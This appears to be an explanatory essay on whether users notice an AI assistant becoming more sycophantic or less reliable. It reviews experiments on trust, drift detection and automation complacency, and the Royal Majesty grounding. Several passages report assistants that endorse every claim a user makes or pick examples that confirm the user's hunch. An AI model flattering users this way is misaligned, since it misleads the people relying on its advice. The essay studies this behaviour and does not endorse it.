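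The rule fails when an adviser is sycophantic. An adviser who copied the participant would agree on every trial and so would look better than one who was never wrong, as did the assistant that endorsed all ten of the café owner's claims. Weighting by confidence wouldn't help, because the copying adviser would also agree with every confident answer. Pescetelli and Yeung point out that the method overrates advisers who share the participant's errors.

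People seem to use the same shortcut with machines. In randomised experiments, Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that people with no information about a model's performance relied on it more when it agreed with them more often on cases where they were confident. These models did not adapt their answers to please users. When an assistant does, the shortcut leads users to rely on it more because it agrees with them.

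### Four experiments with and without feedback

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether people need outside feedback. Across four experiments, 1,057 participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, such as whether a billiard ball or a scale model of the Earth the same size is smoother. They then discussed five of their answers with an adviser (usually GPT-4.5) instructed to argue for a particular answer.

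In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer. The researchers recorded how often people switched to the assistant's side in that last conversation:

| | Assistant had been right every time | Right half the time | Wrong every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: feedback, participants unsure | 95% | 80% | 61% |
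| Experiment 2: no feedback, participants unsure | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3: feedback, participants sure and correct | 67% | – | 21% |
| Experiment 3: no feedback, participants sure and correct | 38% | – | 48% |

When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they relied much more on an assistant with a good record. When they didn't, the record made no detectable difference. In the second experiment, nearly everyone switched answers, so the record could have made little difference. The third experiment is more convincing because it randomly assigned people to feedback or no feedback and ended with a question on which they were correct and, on average, 95% confident. Without feedback, the consistently wrong assistant persuaded somewhat more people than the accurate one, but the gap was not significant (p = 0.35). With 97 people in those two groups, the data can't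 exclude an advantage of around 10 points for the accurate assistant, compared with its 46-point advantage when people got feedback.

In the third experiment the assistant's last answer was always false, so everyone who switched to it made a mistake. Feedback protected people from the assistant that had always been wrong. But it made people whose assistant had been accurate more likely to accept the false answer, and 67% of them gave up a correct one, compared with 38% of those who had the same assistant without feedback. Anyone whose good assistant gets worse is in a similar position.

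Trust in the AI also started high. In the fourth experiment, which used GPT-5 and gave everyone feedback, participants sided with the AI in 83% of their first disagreements with it, compared with 50% for human advisers. A record of being right raised trust in the AI only slightly, if at all, while a mixed record lowered it. If trust in AI is mostly lost rather than earned, as Jones and colleagues conclude, then a user without feedback has little reason to lose it.

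The design explains much of the difference between these results and those of the dots experiment. Each participant had been wrong on half of the first four questions, and the assistant agreed with them on half. Accurate and inaccurate assistants therefore agreed equally often, so participants could not use agreement to judge accuracy. They had only the arguments to go on, and could not tell from those how reliable the assistant was.

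People's confidence in their answers was also a poor substitute for outside feedback. Of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence, 45% were wrong. The questions were deliberately tricky, so confidence is probably a better guide on ordinary questions.

None of these assistants was sycophantic, and all of them often disagreed with participants, so the experiments show only indirectly what happens when pushback disappears. If arguments alone don't reveal how reliable an assistant is, users judge it by whether it agrees with them, and sycophancy makes that misleading. The participants were also mostly undergraduates whose pay didn't depend on their answers, and they had five short conversations in one sitting. People might learn more over months of use.

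Outside the laboratory, though, feedback is rarely as prompt or clear as it was for these participants. Jones and colleagues point out that the results of career or financial advice may take a long time to appear and depend on many things besides the advice. The owner may blame the rent or the weather if her second café fails, and if it succeeds she will never learn whether the objection she didn't hear was a good one.

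### Suspicion that doesn't reach the source

The conversations contained some evidence of whether the assistant was right. In the third experiment's first four discussions without feedback, the assistant won 81% of disagreements when it argued for a true answer and 48% when it argued for a false one. When a one-line hint replaced the discussion, the difference disappeared (25% for true answers and 32% for false ones). Discussing an answer seems to help people spot a false one, mainly when they are already confident of the right answer.

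Yet people who had resisted false claims from a consistently wrong assistant were no more wary of it in the last conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that these participants were sure enough to keep their own answers, but not sure enough to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

Participants' ratings partly reflected how accurate the assistants were, even though their behaviour did not. After the second experiment, which gave no feedback, people rated the accurate assistant as wrong less often (3.0 on a seven-point scale) than the other two, but they gave the same rating (4.0) to the assistant that had been wrong half the time and the one that had been wrong every time. In the third experiment, people without feedback rated the inaccurate assistant as less persuasive and more deceptive, but their estimates of how often it erred showed no reliable difference.

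People sometimes followed an assistant's advice even when they clearly judged it unreliable. Participants in the first experiment, who had feedback, rated the consistently wrong assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but it still persuaded 61% of them in the last conversation. They were unsure of their own answers to that question, so they may have thought poor advice was better than a guess. Even if many users said in a survey that their assistant had become less reliable, that would not show that they relied on it any less.

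Assistants also occasionally revealed that they were wrong by abandoning the answer they were instructed to defend. They abandoned it in 8% of the conversations in which it was false and in only one of the 1,467 in which it was true. With these assistants, abandoning an answer was therefore a nearly perfect sign that it was false. A sycophantic assistant also abandons correct answers, so its user can't draw the same conclusion.

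### Examples that always fit

A sycophantic assistant can also give answers that are each true but misleading as a set. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths consider a user who has a hunch and asks a chatbot for more evidence. An unbiased chatbot would draw an example from the world, but a sycophantic one chooses an example that fits the hunch. The user doesn't know this and treats the example as an independent observation.

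Suppose a hidden rule accepts any three even numbers, and a user thinks that rule and a narrower one, "even numbers rising by two", are equally likely. If one in ten randomly chosen even triples rises by two, an unbiased example will refute the narrow rule nine times in ten. But if the user has proposed the narrow rule, the sycophantic chatbot offers something like 8-10-12. This fits both rules, but a random choice would be ten times likelier to produce it under the narrow one, so her confidence in that rule rises from 50% to 91%. A second such example raises it to 99%.

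If half of a large group of users propose each rule, then after one sycophantic example, 55% of them are 91% sure of the narrow rule and 45% have ruled it out. Their average belief in it is still 50%. Batista and Griffiths prove that, in general, sycophantic examples leave average belief unchanged. Unbiased examples would have cut it to 9% here.

They tested the idea with 557 people, using a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had three rounds to work out the rule, which was that all three numbers must be even. In each round they stated a guess and how sure they were of it, and GPT-5.1 then gave them another example. The groups differed in how the chatbot chose its examples:

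| How the chatbot chose examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| From a fixed list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default behaviour, with no instructions on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |

A fifth chatbot was instructed to praise participants but had no instructions about examples, and 11.8% of the people who used it found the rule. Praise therefore doesn't seem to have been what held people back. The default chatbot misled people without being instructed to. Batista and Griffiths call its results statistically equivalent to those of the chatbot that fitted its examples to people's guesses, but their test would have allowed a difference of nearly 12 percentage points, which is more than the discovery rate in either group. The gap of almost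 24 points between the default chatbot and the random list is a firmer result.

The puzzle is abstract, and participants had nothing at stake. They also dropped out at different rates, with 16% of the random-list group giving no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose examples fitted their guesses. But the 62-point difference in confidence between the random-list and default groups is too large for uneven dropout to explain.

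The random-list chatbot would have felt worse to use than the default one, even though it left people with a more accurate sense of what they knew. They kept seeing their guesses fail, and most never found the rule, so they ended up rightly unsure. People with the default chatbot became slightly more confident, and nearly all of them were wrong. Deliberate contradiction helped less than the random list did, so more pushback is not automatically more informative. The random-list group did better without being told whether their guesses were right, because the researchers had fixed the list before anyone guessed.

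## Whether small and gradual changes are noticed

The declines that users noticed at OpenAI and Anthropic were large or abrupt. An assistant could also gradually stop challenging users over many months, but most of the evidence about such gradual changes comes from simpler tools. In a laboratory, researchers can lower a tool's accuracy by a known amount without telling users and see who reacts. They can also leave the accuracy unchanged and count how many people still report a decline, which nobody could do with the public complaints.

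### When watching for a decline is the task

In *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 60 people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an automated aid. Each person completed twelve scenarios, which began with 60 to 100 training trials so that people learned what to expect from the aid. In these trials, it was right either 75% or 90% of the time. Over the next 100 trials, its accuracy either stayed the same or was 5 or 10 percentage points lower, and participants were not notified of any drop. They checked the aid's verdicts throughout and pressed a "Failure" button when they first judged that it had become less reliable.

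The curves that Tan and colleagues fitted to the results imply the following chances that a typical participant had pressed the button:

| Accuracy in training | Trials since training | No loss | 5-point loss | 10-point loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 20 | 2% | 5% | 14% |
| 75% | 60 | 14% | 40% | 73% |
| 75% | 100 | 31% | 68% | 91% |
| 90% | 20 | 1% | 3% | 14% |
| 90% | 60 | 4% | 28% | 79% |
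| 90% | 100 | 9% | 55% | 94% |

People nearly always noticed a 10-point loss in accuracy within 100 trials, but few noticed it within 20. The 5-point loss was much harder to notice. When the aid had started at 90%, a typical participant was only slightly more likely than not to have reported the loss after 100 trials, even though the aid was now making 50% more errors.

The "no loss" column shows false reports. With the less accurate aid, almost a third of typical participants would have reported a decline that had not happened, so some of the 68% who reported the 5-point loss would probably have pressed the button even without a loss.

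Inattention does not seem to explain the missed declines, because 100 trials provide too little evidence for even someone who carefully counted errors to do much better. An aid that is right 90% of the time makes about 10 errors in 100 trials, and one that is right 85% of the time makes about 15. If the errors fall at random, a person who reports a failure at the fifteenth error will catch the 5-point loss 54% of the time and give a false report 7% of the time. The typical participant's rates were 55% and 9%.

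Tan and colleagues summarise the curves with a threshold, the loss of accuracy by which half of the reports would have been made. Between 20 and 100 trials, it fell from 18.2 points to 2.5 for the aid that started at 75%, and from 15.7 to 4.6 for the aid that started at 90%. The figures for 20 trials are extrapolations, since nobody experienced a loss of more than 10 points. With the less accurate aid, people were readier to press the button whether or not anything had changed, and their reports rose less steeply with the size of the loss, so its lower final threshold doesn't mean that they were more sensitive to its decline.

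Tan and colleagues suggest that a good record leads people to treat the first few errors as bad luck. That would apply to a user whose assistant has served her well for a year. It is also sensible reasoning, given the lower rate of false reports.

People differed greatly in how readily they pressed the button. In the fitted model, someone one standard deviation less ready than average had a 16% chance of reporting the 5-point loss from 90% within 100 trials, while someone one standard deviation readier than average had an 89% chance. But the readier person also had a 39% chance of reporting a decline when there was none. The first users to complain about a real change may therefore include many who also complain when nothing has changed.

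The aid's errors were false alarms in half of the scenarios and missed scratches in the other half. A missing objection is more like a missed scratch, but the reanalysis pools the two kinds of error, so it doesn't show whether people found declines involving missed scratches harder to notice.

### Estimates that lag behind the tool

Most people who use an AI assistant have no failure button and aren't looking for a decline. They may still form an impression of how good the assistant is and revise it. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, used three earlier experiments by Hutchinson and colleagues to study how such impressions change.

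In a set of experiments, 240 students classified ships on a map using an aid whose accuracy changed without warning. After each ship, they saw the right answer and estimated the probability that the aid would be right next time. On average, their estimates moved in the right direction but lagged behind the aid's true accuracy and never fully caught up. The most recent result had a particularly large effect on the estimates.

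Strickland and colleagues compared several explanations of how the students learned. The simplest of the successful ones is called a delta rule:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong. The version that fitted best overall keeps two such estimates at once, a slow one with a low learning rate and a fast one with a high learning rate. The student normally uses the slow estimate. When the two differ by more than some threshold, which suggests that the world has changed, the student switches to the fast one.

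In one of the experiments, the aid was 90% accurate for the first 40 ships, dropped for the next 40, and then went back to 90%. For the group with the smallest drop, to 70%, the fitted learning rates averaged 0.01 for the slow estimate and 0.21 for the fast one, and the threshold averaged 0.33. These averages may not describe any one student, but they show how the rule works. If both estimates are at 90% when the drop begins, the slow one will on average have fallen only to about 83% after 40 ships. The fast one falls to 71% after one error and 56% after two in a row, but the student switches only after a third in a row, when the gap between the two estimates passes the threshold.

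Under this rule, a cluster of errors sets off a rapid change of mind, while the same number of errors spread out may not. If people judge AI assistants similarly, a user's opinion of a slowly worsening assistant might sink a little without her ever noticing a change. Strickland and colleagues didn't test a slow decline, so this is only an inference from their model.

Some students did not seem to update at all. Strickland and colleagues could identify a clear best model for 83% of students. Among those in the experiment with the temporary drop, a model with no learning best fitted 4% when accuracy fell to 30%, 26% when it fell to 50%, and 47% when it fell to 70%. The groups were small, and some of these students may not have been trying. Still, we would expect this pattern if many people ignore a change until it is big enough to matter to them.

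The students made at most 160 decisions with the aid. Strickland and colleagues think people with much longer experience might grow confident in their estimate and stop revising it unless something notable happened. Someone who has used the same assistant every day for two years may be in that position.

### Trust that stays where it started

People's trust in a tool is a broader attitude than their estimate of its accuracy, and it follows changes in the tool less closely. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, 2024), people picked out the dominant colour in an image with advice from an automated aid. Over 300 trials, the aid's accuracy fell from 100% to 50% for one group and rose from 50% to 100% for another.

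Trust fell both in the group whose aid got worse and in the group whose aid got better. This makes it harder to tell whether the first group noticed the decline, because some of their loss of trust might have happened even with an aid that wasn't declining. In a second experiment, where the aid improved from 70% to 100%, trust rose. Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that trust is hard to rebuild after people have used a bad tool. The aid's accuracy affected trust more when people were more confident in their own ability.

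Two later experiments from the same laboratory found even less change in trust. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, asked 80 people whether images with a 51-to-49 color split contained more blue or more orange. The aid's accuracy changed by 10 points every 50 trials, and participants never learned the right answers. Every ten trials, they rated how much they agreed that they could trust the system. Trust did not change significantly in either direction, and the two groups did not differ.

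Participants' behavior, however, did differ between the two aids. They gave an answer, saw the aid's recommendation and then gave a final answer. When the two disagreed, people with the improving aid became slightly more likely to switch to its answer as the experiment went on, and people with the declining aid became slightly less likely to. The difference between these trends was significant, though neither trend was significant by itself. Perhaps people weighed each recommendation against what they had seen in the image, and so resisted somewhat more of the wrong ones without forming a view of the aid as a whole. Students who argued with the consistently wrong assistant in the experiments by Jones and colleagues did something similar. This protection was limited, since participants' final accuracy still fell along with the aid's.

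Telling people the right answers may not be enough to make their trust follow an aid's accuracy. Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, gave 80 people the right answer after every trial and expected trust to adjust. Instead, people who started with a perfect aid trusted it more throughout than people who started with a poor one, and there was no significant sign of the gap closing. By the last 50 trials, the first group's aid was no better than chance and the second group's was always right. The statistical test of the gap in trust appears to count each person's repeated ratings as separate observations, which would make the result look more certain than it is. Still, it is surprising that such a large change in accuracy had no visible effect on trust when people could see the answers.

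It also conflicts with the ship experiments, where people saw the answers and their estimates did change. One likely reason is that the questions differed. Hutchinson and colleagues asked for the probability that the next answer would be right, which directs attention to the recent record. Responding to "I can trust the automated system" requires a general judgment, which someone may be slow to revise even after noticing more mistakes. The changes also came in steps of 10 points in one case and up to 60 in the other.

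Steady trust ratings are therefore weak evidence either that an AI assistant has stayed the same or that its users have noticed no change.

### A sudden collapse at chess

Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed a chess experiment that involved a much larger decline. In it, 100 people who knew the rules each solved 30 puzzles. For each puzzle, they chose a move, saw an AI's suggestion, made their final move, and then learned whether that move was advantageous. For half of them, the AI suggested a good move 80% of the time in the first 20 puzzles and 20% of the time in the last ten. Its bad suggestions always left the player at a disadvantage.

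The share of final moves that were good fell from 69.6% in the ten puzzles before the change to 20.8% in the five after it, then rose to 32.8% in the last five. The moves people chose before seeing the AI's suggestion showed no comparable drop, so the puzzles had not suddenly become harder. Liu also compared each player with their own earlier results, leaving out two whose starting level was too low. Only 8.3% of the other 48 got back to at least 90% of their starting level by the end.

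The players were not warned that the AI's performance would change. Carnegie Mellon University's *Human designers' dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate*, which describes the project that included the chess study, says the change came "without notice". Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe the procedure in *Data on human decision, feedback, and confidence*. They mention explaining the task, offering a prize for high scores and giving players three practice puzzles, but not telling them that the AI would change.

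A player who spotted the change at once and ignored the AI from then on would still have done worse than before, having lost a good adviser, unless they were as good at chess as the AI had been. The fall to 20.8% is therefore not clear evidence that players failed to notice, even though a player who accepted every suggestion would have scored about 20%. Liu's figures for final moves do not separate the effect of following bad advice from the effect of losing good advice. The partial recovery suggests that some people were adapting.

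In the original analysis of the chess experiment, *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves*, Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that players often blamed themselves for bad results and so kept relying on an AI that was performing badly. Whether they took its advice depended more on their confidence in themselves than on their confidence in the AI. A player who follows a bad suggestion and loses points may conclude that they are bad at chess and become more inclined to follow the next one. Some students in the debugging experiment by Bo and colleagues blamed themselves in much the same way.

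Not everyone found the right explanation, even with a drop from 80% to 20% and feedback after every move. A user whose assistant stops objecting would get a weaker signal and no feedback, and would probably have several explanations that are more comfortable than the right one.

### Getting used to each step

All of these tools changed in steps, and some of the steps were very large. Research on perception suggests that a change is much harder to notice when each step is tiny.

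In 2004, Andrew Hollingworth and John Henderson repeatedly showed people a photograph-like view of a scene, rotating the viewpoint by one degree each time. People often failed to notice the rotation and came to accept a clearly different view as the original. In a further experiment, people who had missed the gradual rotation reliably noticed when the scene returned to the original view in a single step.

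That last result shows that the viewers could tell the first view from the last. They missed the rotation because their memory of the scene updated as it turned, so they compared each new view with the one just before it, which always differed by one degree. When the original view came back, it looked out of place.

If something similar happens with assistants, a user's idea of how often her assistant normally objects would shift as the assistant changed. She would compare this week's replies with last week's and find them much the same. If the developer restored last year's version overnight, she might well find it strangely argumentative. This is speculation, because remembering a view for a few seconds is very different from remembering a year of advice. But it suggests that keeping old replies would be more useful than trying to recall them, because saved replies don't change.

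A study of dishonesty comes closer to judging advice. In 2009, Francesca Gino and Max Bazerman reported four experiments in which participants monitored other people for misconduct. In one set-up, participants decided whether to approve another person's estimate of the money in a jar of pennies, and that person had a reason to exaggerate. Participants were less likely to object when the exaggeration grew gradually over many rounds than when it rose all at once. Gino and Bazerman attributed at least part of the difference to participants not noticing the gradual change.

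The finding fits the rotating scenes, but an argument about AI assistants shouldn't rely heavily on it. Harvard has since concluded that Gino committed research misconduct in papers other than the 2009 one, a conclusion Gino disputes.

### When objections become rare

Another line of research may point the other way. In 2018, David Levari and colleagues showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked them whether each dot was blue. The share of blue dots stayed the same for some people and fell from half to 6% for others. As blue dots became rare, the second group began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. This happened even when the researchers warned them that blue dots would become less common or offered them money for consistent answers. The researchers found the same pattern when people judged whether faces looked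 threatening and whether research proposals were unethical.

Here people became more sensitive to what was left instead of getting used to the change. Suppose the café owner's assistant used to tell her outright when a plan was risky, and now at most remarks that she may want to look at last year's figures. Early on, she might have read that remark as routine. Now that blunt objections are rare, it may strike her as a real challenge and prompt her to check the figures. She would then lose less from the drop in pushback than you would expect from counting blunt objections.

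The same shift would make the decline harder to see. If she counts milder and milder remarks as challenges, she'll feel that the assistant challenges her about as often as before. Being more sensitive helps her only if the reply still contains a mild remark. If it leaves out last year's figures and the bakery altogether, she has nothing to pick up on.

Widening standards could also explain why Chatbot Arena's voters grew harsher towards models that hadn't changed. As bad answers become rarer, people may start to count smaller flaws as bad. Nobody has tested this explanation, or whether the effect extends from judging dots, faces and proposals to judging objections in a conversation.

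### How many claims a user would need

Psychology aside, anyone can learn only a limited amount from counting objections. Suppose an update cuts the pushback rate from 16% to 10%, as in the café owner's case earlier, and she keeps a perfect record. How many claims would she need from before and after the update to tell the two rates apart?

The usual standard is a test that wrongly announces a change 5% of the time when there is none and catches a real change of this size 80% of the time. The number of claims in each period is then approximately:

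(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.16 × 0.84 + 0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.16 − 0.10)² ≈ 490

The first bracket sets how strict the test is, the second measures how much the counts vary by chance, and the divisor is the square of the difference she is looking for. If she makes five checkable claims a day, she needs 14 weeks of records from before the update and 14 from after. People who consult an assistant about a serious decision once or twice a month would need many years of records.

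With 50 claims in each period, she would expect eight objections before the update and five after it. But these counts vary so much by chance that almost a quarter of the time she would see at least as many objections after the update as before.

Larger falls are much easier to detect:

| Pushback rate falls from 16% to | Claims needed in each period |
|---|---|
| 13% | about 2,160 |
| 10% | about 490 |
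| 8% | about 255 |
| 4% | about 95 |

If the assistant stopped objecting altogether, she could tell after about 18 claims, because an assistant that still objected to 16% of claims would accept 18 in a row less than 5% of the time. If she already knew the old rate precisely from long experience, she would also need fewer claims to detect the fall to 10%, about 260 after the update.

A gradual decline is much harder to detect from month to month than from start to end. Suppose the rate at which an assistant challenges a user's claims falls from 16% to 10% over a year, or half a point a month. The user would need about 83,000 claims in each month to distinguish one month's rate from the next, but only 490 at each end of the year to distinguish the starting rate from the final one. Someone whose standard shifts along with the assistant, like the viewers of the rotating scene, is in effect comparing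 one month with the next.

All these figures assume that her claims stay similar in kind and that an objection to one doesn't affect the chance of an objection to another. Neither assumption holds in real conversations. If she spends the spring planning a second shop and the summer asking for recipes, the pushback rate will change even if the assistant behaves the same way. And even if she were certain that the rate had fallen, the reason could be that she was making fewer mistakes.

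A company with millions of conversations has enough data to detect a small change. But a user who says after two weeks that her assistant has become slightly less critical is almost certainly guessing or relying on something other than how often it challenged her.

### What carries over to conversation

A user may well have more to go on than how often the assistant pushes back. A change in tone can show in nearly every reply, whereas a fall in pushback from 16% to 10% alters only about six replies in a hundred, and those six look normal. The change in tone is probably a large part of why users noticed the GPT-4o update within days. Conversation also supplies reasons, wording and a written history, none of which came with a verdict about a scratch. A user who knows a subject well may become suspicious after a single absurd endorsement.

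In other respects the laboratory tasks are easier than ordinary use. Tan and colleagues told people to look out for a decline, trained them on the aid's normal performance, and gave them a hundred similar trials in which they could check each verdict. The café owner is busy running her shop, her questions vary from day to day, and she can't see when the assistant has failed to make an objection. So the detection rates for scratches show how much evidence people need under good conditions, and shouldn't be read as estimates for conversation. Even with those advantages, people rarely detected a 10-point loss within 20 trials.

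The results that rest on arithmetic seem most likely to apply to AI assistants, because establishing a small difference in how often rare events occur takes many observations, whatever the events are. The findings about trust are less secure, since they conflict with each other even for simple aids. The findings from rotating scenes and coloured dots are even less directly applicable, and are best treated as sources of hypotheses about assistants.

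In the closest experiment with a chatbot, by Sun and Wang, participants showed little sign of noticing when a chatbot moved towards their opinion. But this happened within a single short conversation, and the chatbots gave up a balanced position, which is not quite the same as no longer raising objections.

Velez and colleagues changed an assistant that people had already used for four weeks, which is more realistic, and the people affected became only slightly more inclined to call it biased. But the change made the chatbot start disagreeing with them rather than stop. Neither experiment reduced an assistant's objections gradually over weeks, so neither shows how far the objections would have to fall before users noticed.

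## Whether users keep checking a tool that usually works

The people who inspected phone screens for scratches noticed most of the larger declines because they checked their aid's results throughout. A user who has stopped checking an assistant could miss a decline of any size. Many researchers who study how people supervise machines think that a machine's good performance itself leads people to check it less.

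### Complacency and bias

Automation complacency means checking a machine less than its failure rate and the stakes warrant. The term comes from aviation. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) quotes a 1976 definition, from the manual for NASA's incident reporting system, that begins with "self-satisfaction which may result in non-vigilance". Later researchers mostly dropped self-satisfaction from the definition and described only the behaviour. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019), current definitions tend to share three elements: a person monitors an automated system, checks it less often than some standard requires, and performs worse as a result.

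Automation bias, which concerns decisions more than monitoring, is the tendency to treat a machine's output as a substitute for looking at the evidence. People may follow a wrong recommendation even though other information contradicts it (an error of commission), or fail to act because the machine raised no alarm (an error of omission). In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students in a simple flight simulation responded to 97% of certain events when they had only ordinary gauges. Students who also had a computerised aid responded to 59% of the same events when the aid failed to flag them.

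The main risk with an assistant that has stopped objecting is errors of omission. The café owner makes one if she never opens last year's accounts because her assistant didn't mention the bakery.

Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviews the research on complacency and automation bias and argues that the two overlap because attention is central to both. People have limited attention, and when they are busy they shift it from the automated task to the tasks they have to do by hand. If the machine works, nothing bad happens, and they learn that they can safely look away. Noticing a failure draws their attention back, but the less they check, the fewer failures they notice, so this correction weakens as the habit grows.

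Eye-tracking experiments support the account. Merritt and colleagues cite several in which people who missed a machine's errors had looked less at the part of the screen that showed those errors. Moving that display to the centre of the screen did not solve the problem, so people can apparently attend to something else even when the evidence is in front of them.

### The same tool every day

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the best-known experiment on complacency. Forty people took part in two experiments, and the team's 1992 report describes the main one, with 24 adults, in detail.

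Each person had three jobs in a computer flight simulation. They used a joystick to keep a target centred, pumped fuel between tanks to hold the levels steady, and supervised a program that watched four gauges. A pointer drifted off centre 16 times in every ten minutes. When the program caught the fault, a red light came on and the program corrected it within four seconds. When the program missed it, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to spot the pointer and press a key. After that the fault corrected itself, so someone who missed it saw no sign that anything had gone wrong.

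The researchers told participants that the program was not completely reliable, that they had to catch whatever it missed, and that they should concentrate on the joystick and the fuel. For one group, the program's reliability never changed. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in every ten minutes for half of the group, and nine for the other half. For a second group, it alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. In both groups, the program missed an average of 4.5 faults per ten-minute block.

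In the first block, the groups did not differ significantly. In each of the next eleven, the people whose program varied caught significantly more of its failures. After the fourth block, they were catching over 80%, while the group with the constant program continued to catch a low percentage. Both groups had done well when they watched the gauges without help. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the program off. The constant group then improved, but still caught fewer faults than the other group.

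Two other results help explain this. When people only had to watch the gauges, they caught the failures very efficiently whether or not reliability varied, so the competing tasks mattered. And within the constant group, people whose program missed seven faults in 16 did not do significantly better than people whose program missed two. Even a mediocre tool made people complacent if its reliability stayed constant. With so few participants, though, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a difference. Merritt and colleagues cite other work in which people caught more failures when the tool was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the job by hand.

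Parasuraman and colleagues explain why constancy matters using psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of premature cognitive commitment. People form a view of something when they first encounter it, and each similar encounter reinforces that view. Someone whose program did well for ten minutes and badly for the next ten could not settle on a view so easily.

An assistant that is almost always good resembles the constant program. If it makes a serious mistake in one reply out of 50 and the user checks one reply in ten, she will find a mistake about once every 500 replies, too seldom to keep her alert. Assistants do vary from one update to the next, but the variable program in the experiment changed by 31 percentage points every ten minutes, and no one has shown that smaller or less frequent changes have the same effect.

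Attention can also drift when there is no other work to do. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, describe an experiment by Stephen Casner and Jonathan Schooler in which pilots flew approaches in a simulator. When the automation did more and they had no interaction with it, the pilots tended to think more about unrelated matters, although they could have used the spare time to plan the rest of the flight. This seems to conflict with the good results from people who had only the gauges to watch, but those people worked in 30-minute sessions with a fault about every 40 seconds. Gouraud and colleagues think complacency and mind wandering are closely linked, but they can't say which leads to the other.

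### Experts and practised operators

The evidence mostly suggests that professionals do no better, even though they know what a failure looks like and have more reason to care. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not remove it. Gouraud and colleagues cite experiments in which air traffic controllers who only watched recorded traffic were poor at detecting conflicts between aircraft.

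In 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues reported an experiment with professional pilots in a simulator. When an automated system gave a false warning of an engine fire, the pilots shut the engine down, although their other instruments showed nothing wrong and they knew enough to reject the warning. Many later remembered other signs of a fire that had not been there.

Expertise still helps people recognise a wrong answer when they check it, but it doesn't determine how often busy people check. They may check less often after years of using a dependable tool.

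### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On the night of 10 June 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground about ten miles east of Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. None of the 1,509 people on board were hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

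The ship had left Bermuda for Boston at midday on 9 June. About 52 minutes later, the cable from the satellite navigation (GPS) antenna came partly loose. The GPS receiver lost its signal and switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, speed and heading, without accounting for wind or current. The receiver gave a series of chirps lasting one second in total and displayed the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a screen about three inches square. The autopilot could not detect the change and kept steering by the estimated positions.

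A light wind from the east-northeast then pushed the ship slowly off course for more than 34 hours. The officers had many chances to find out:

| Evidence | Did it depend on the GPS receiver or its inputs? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| "SOL" and "DR" on the receiver | Yes | Officers copied the coordinates but testified that they never saw the letters |
| Alarm for bad position data | Yes | It compared two estimates made from the same compass and speed readings, so it stayed silent |
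| Hourly positions plotted on the chart | Yes | They agreed with the autopilot's display |
| Loran-C, a radio navigation system | No | Nobody compared it with the GPS systematically |
| Depth alarm | No | It was set to 0 metres instead of the usual 3, so it could not sound |
| Buoys marking the shipping lane | No | One officer mistook another buoy for the first, and the next officer never saw the second |
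| Lookouts' reports of lights and discoloured water | No | The officer on watch acknowledged them and did nothing |

The crew plotted the ship's position by hand every hour, and the captain repeatedly visited or phoned the bridge to ask about progress. But the plotted positions came from the same GPS receiver that the autopilot's map used, so the two were bound to match. The officers were checking the GPS against itself, much as Roxanne did with her petrol gauge.

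The alarm for bad position data had the same weakness, and the officers apparently did not know it. It had usually sounded when the GPS had problems, so they had come to rely on it and stopped watching the receiver. They were treating a backup warning as their main source of information, which the NTSB calls a primary/backup inversion, a term from the aviation researchers Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry.

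If the depth alarm had been set properly, it might have warned the crew as much as 40 minutes before the grounding. The Loran-C could have warned them much earlier. It showed the ship's true position after the accident, and investigators found no evidence that it had failed during the voyage. The chief officer testified that he compared it with the GPS at five and six o'clock that evening and found the two positions about a mile apart. This is hard to believe, because the ship was probably more than ten miles off its track by then. The NTSB concluded that nobody had been deliberately cross-checking the two systems.

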